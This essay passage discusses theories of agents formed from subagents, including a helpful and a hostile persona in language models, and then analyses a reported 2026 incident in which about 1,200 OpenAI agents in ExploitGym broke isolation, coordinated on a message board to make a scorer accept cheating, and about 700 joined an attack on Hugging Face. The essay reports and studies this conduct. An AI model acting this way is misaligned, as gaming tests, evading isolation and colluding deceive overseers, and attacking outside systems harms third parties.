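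Having three outcomes doesn't guarantee that some weighting will benefit both friends. Suppose one gives the restaurant 90%, the other gives the cinema 90%, and each gives 5% to each remaining option. Both lose at every possible weighting. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any number of agents, some combinations have no weighting that benefits everyone.

Another theorem, closer to Kulveit's worry about cults, shows that an agent can gain from joining a group while a part of that agent loses. Suppose the first friend has mixed feelings about karaoke. One part of them gives it 0.2%, another gives it about 17%, and together they produce the original 2%. The friend still gains from the logarithmic pool, but the welfare of the part that dislikes karaoke falls from −0.297 to −0.435.

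Lee and colleagues apply this to language models that have a helpful persona and a hostile one, which they call Luigi and Waluigi. If training gives more weight to Luigi but the model's overall behaviour has to stay nearly the same, another change must offset the increase. If Waluigi is the only persona that opposes Luigi, and training doesn't reduce the weight of any other persona, Waluigi's weight has to rise. Lee and colleagues derive this result from their assumptions and don't claim to have found such personas in any particular model.

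They also prove that any agent's probabilities can come from any number of different subagents. Someone who knows only that the first friend gives karaoke a 2% probability can't tell whether the friend has conflicting parts or just doesn't like karaoke much. Being able to decompose an agent into parts is therefore not evidence that the parts exist. To show that they do, researchers would have to find them inside the system and intervene on them.

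The theory's treatment of probabilities as preferences is also questionable. A pessimist may expect to fail an exam without wanting to, yet by the theory's definition would be better off if failure became more likely. Filan raised a similar problem in his interview with Kulveit, when they discussed active inference, which inspired this approach. We should revise a belief that doesn't match the world, but we try to change the world when it doesn't match a desire. Kulveit said that active inference deals with this by treating some beliefs as fixed. For example, a body "believes" that it is at a healthy temperature and acts to make that true instead of changing the belief. Lee and colagues' model doesn't separate such fixed beliefs from ordinary expectations.

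### Agents that found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The three investigators, from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI.

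Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They wanted a general way to make the automatic scorer accept cheating. The attack grew out of this project, mainly because the agents hoped to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI wasn't running the check that the agents were trying to get around.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "sprawling hierarchy" of agents with a boss. The agent that set up the main message board passed its work to another agent, which had the same task and a larger budget. This successor sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated work to others. The agents also developed rules for vetoing actions and deciding which agent was responsible for shared resources.

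Calling the successor a "boss" overstates its control. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to it. Its share of assignments fell from about 20% at first to about 5% by the time of the attack, when other coordinators had become more active. Agents also clashed and duplicated one another's work. The group looks more like a loose coalition with several organisers than a single chain of command.

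The group still did things that its members probably couldn't have done alone. Some agents ran experiments that might ruin their own chance of passing but would give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left, and sometimes put considerable pressure on them. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* (2026) reports that the agents put the group's objectives ahead of their own goals.

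### One agent or many copies?

The message board helped the agents pursue a larger goal than passing one task, gave them more ways to pursue it, and let the work continue when an agent ran out of budget. Treating the group as an agent that wanted to fool the scorer would also have helped predict what it did next. When the attack began to make progress, over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board and still active quickly joined in.

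But the same behaviour could come from many separate agents with the same aim. A general way to cheat would have helped each of them, so they had a selfish reason to share discoveries. Most of the activity also came from copies of one model. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of it to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If 90% of a model's copies would join an attack after reading the same message, a 90% turnout is not evidence that anything directed them as a group.

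The agents' willingness to take risks for one another is better evidence of a shared goal, but it also has a simpler explanation. Many volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. An agent that thinks it has a 2% chance of passing gives up very little by volunteering, so a slight inclination to help others would be enough to explain its choice. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had a general inclination to help their "peers". It would be useful to know how often agents with a 60% chance of passing volunteered, because they would give up far more.

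The formal theories don't settle whether the agents on the message board acted as one agent. They clearly had policies that were acceptable to all of them, as Bennett's condition requires, but copies that never communicated would also meet that condition. In Lee and colleagues' model, identical agents gain nothing from pooling, because the pool is identical to each agent. But the agents on the message board benefited from sharing information and dividing up work, and the model represents neither.

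Another way to look for a collective agent is to see whether a group recovers after losing important members. On July 12, many agents stopped at about the same time, including all the known central coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply, perhaps because the group depended on its coordinators, but it had also lost many ordinary members and had learned little about the scorer. The investigators don't know why so many agents stopped together.

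The investigators couldn't run the model responsible for most of the activity. They also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse it. Their figures for who assigned work to whom are therefore uncertain.

Controlled experiments in a simulation, with no access to real targets, could give a clearer answer. Researchers could give some agents tasks they can pass honestly and see whether they sacrifice their own scores for the group. They could also remove only the coordinators and compare the result with removing the same number of agents at random. If other agents took over the coordinators' work and continued the project even when it no longer helped them individually, that would be good reason to say the group had its own goal. If each agent left as soon as it could pass its own task, a shared aim among many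 copies would be enough to explain the group's behaviour.
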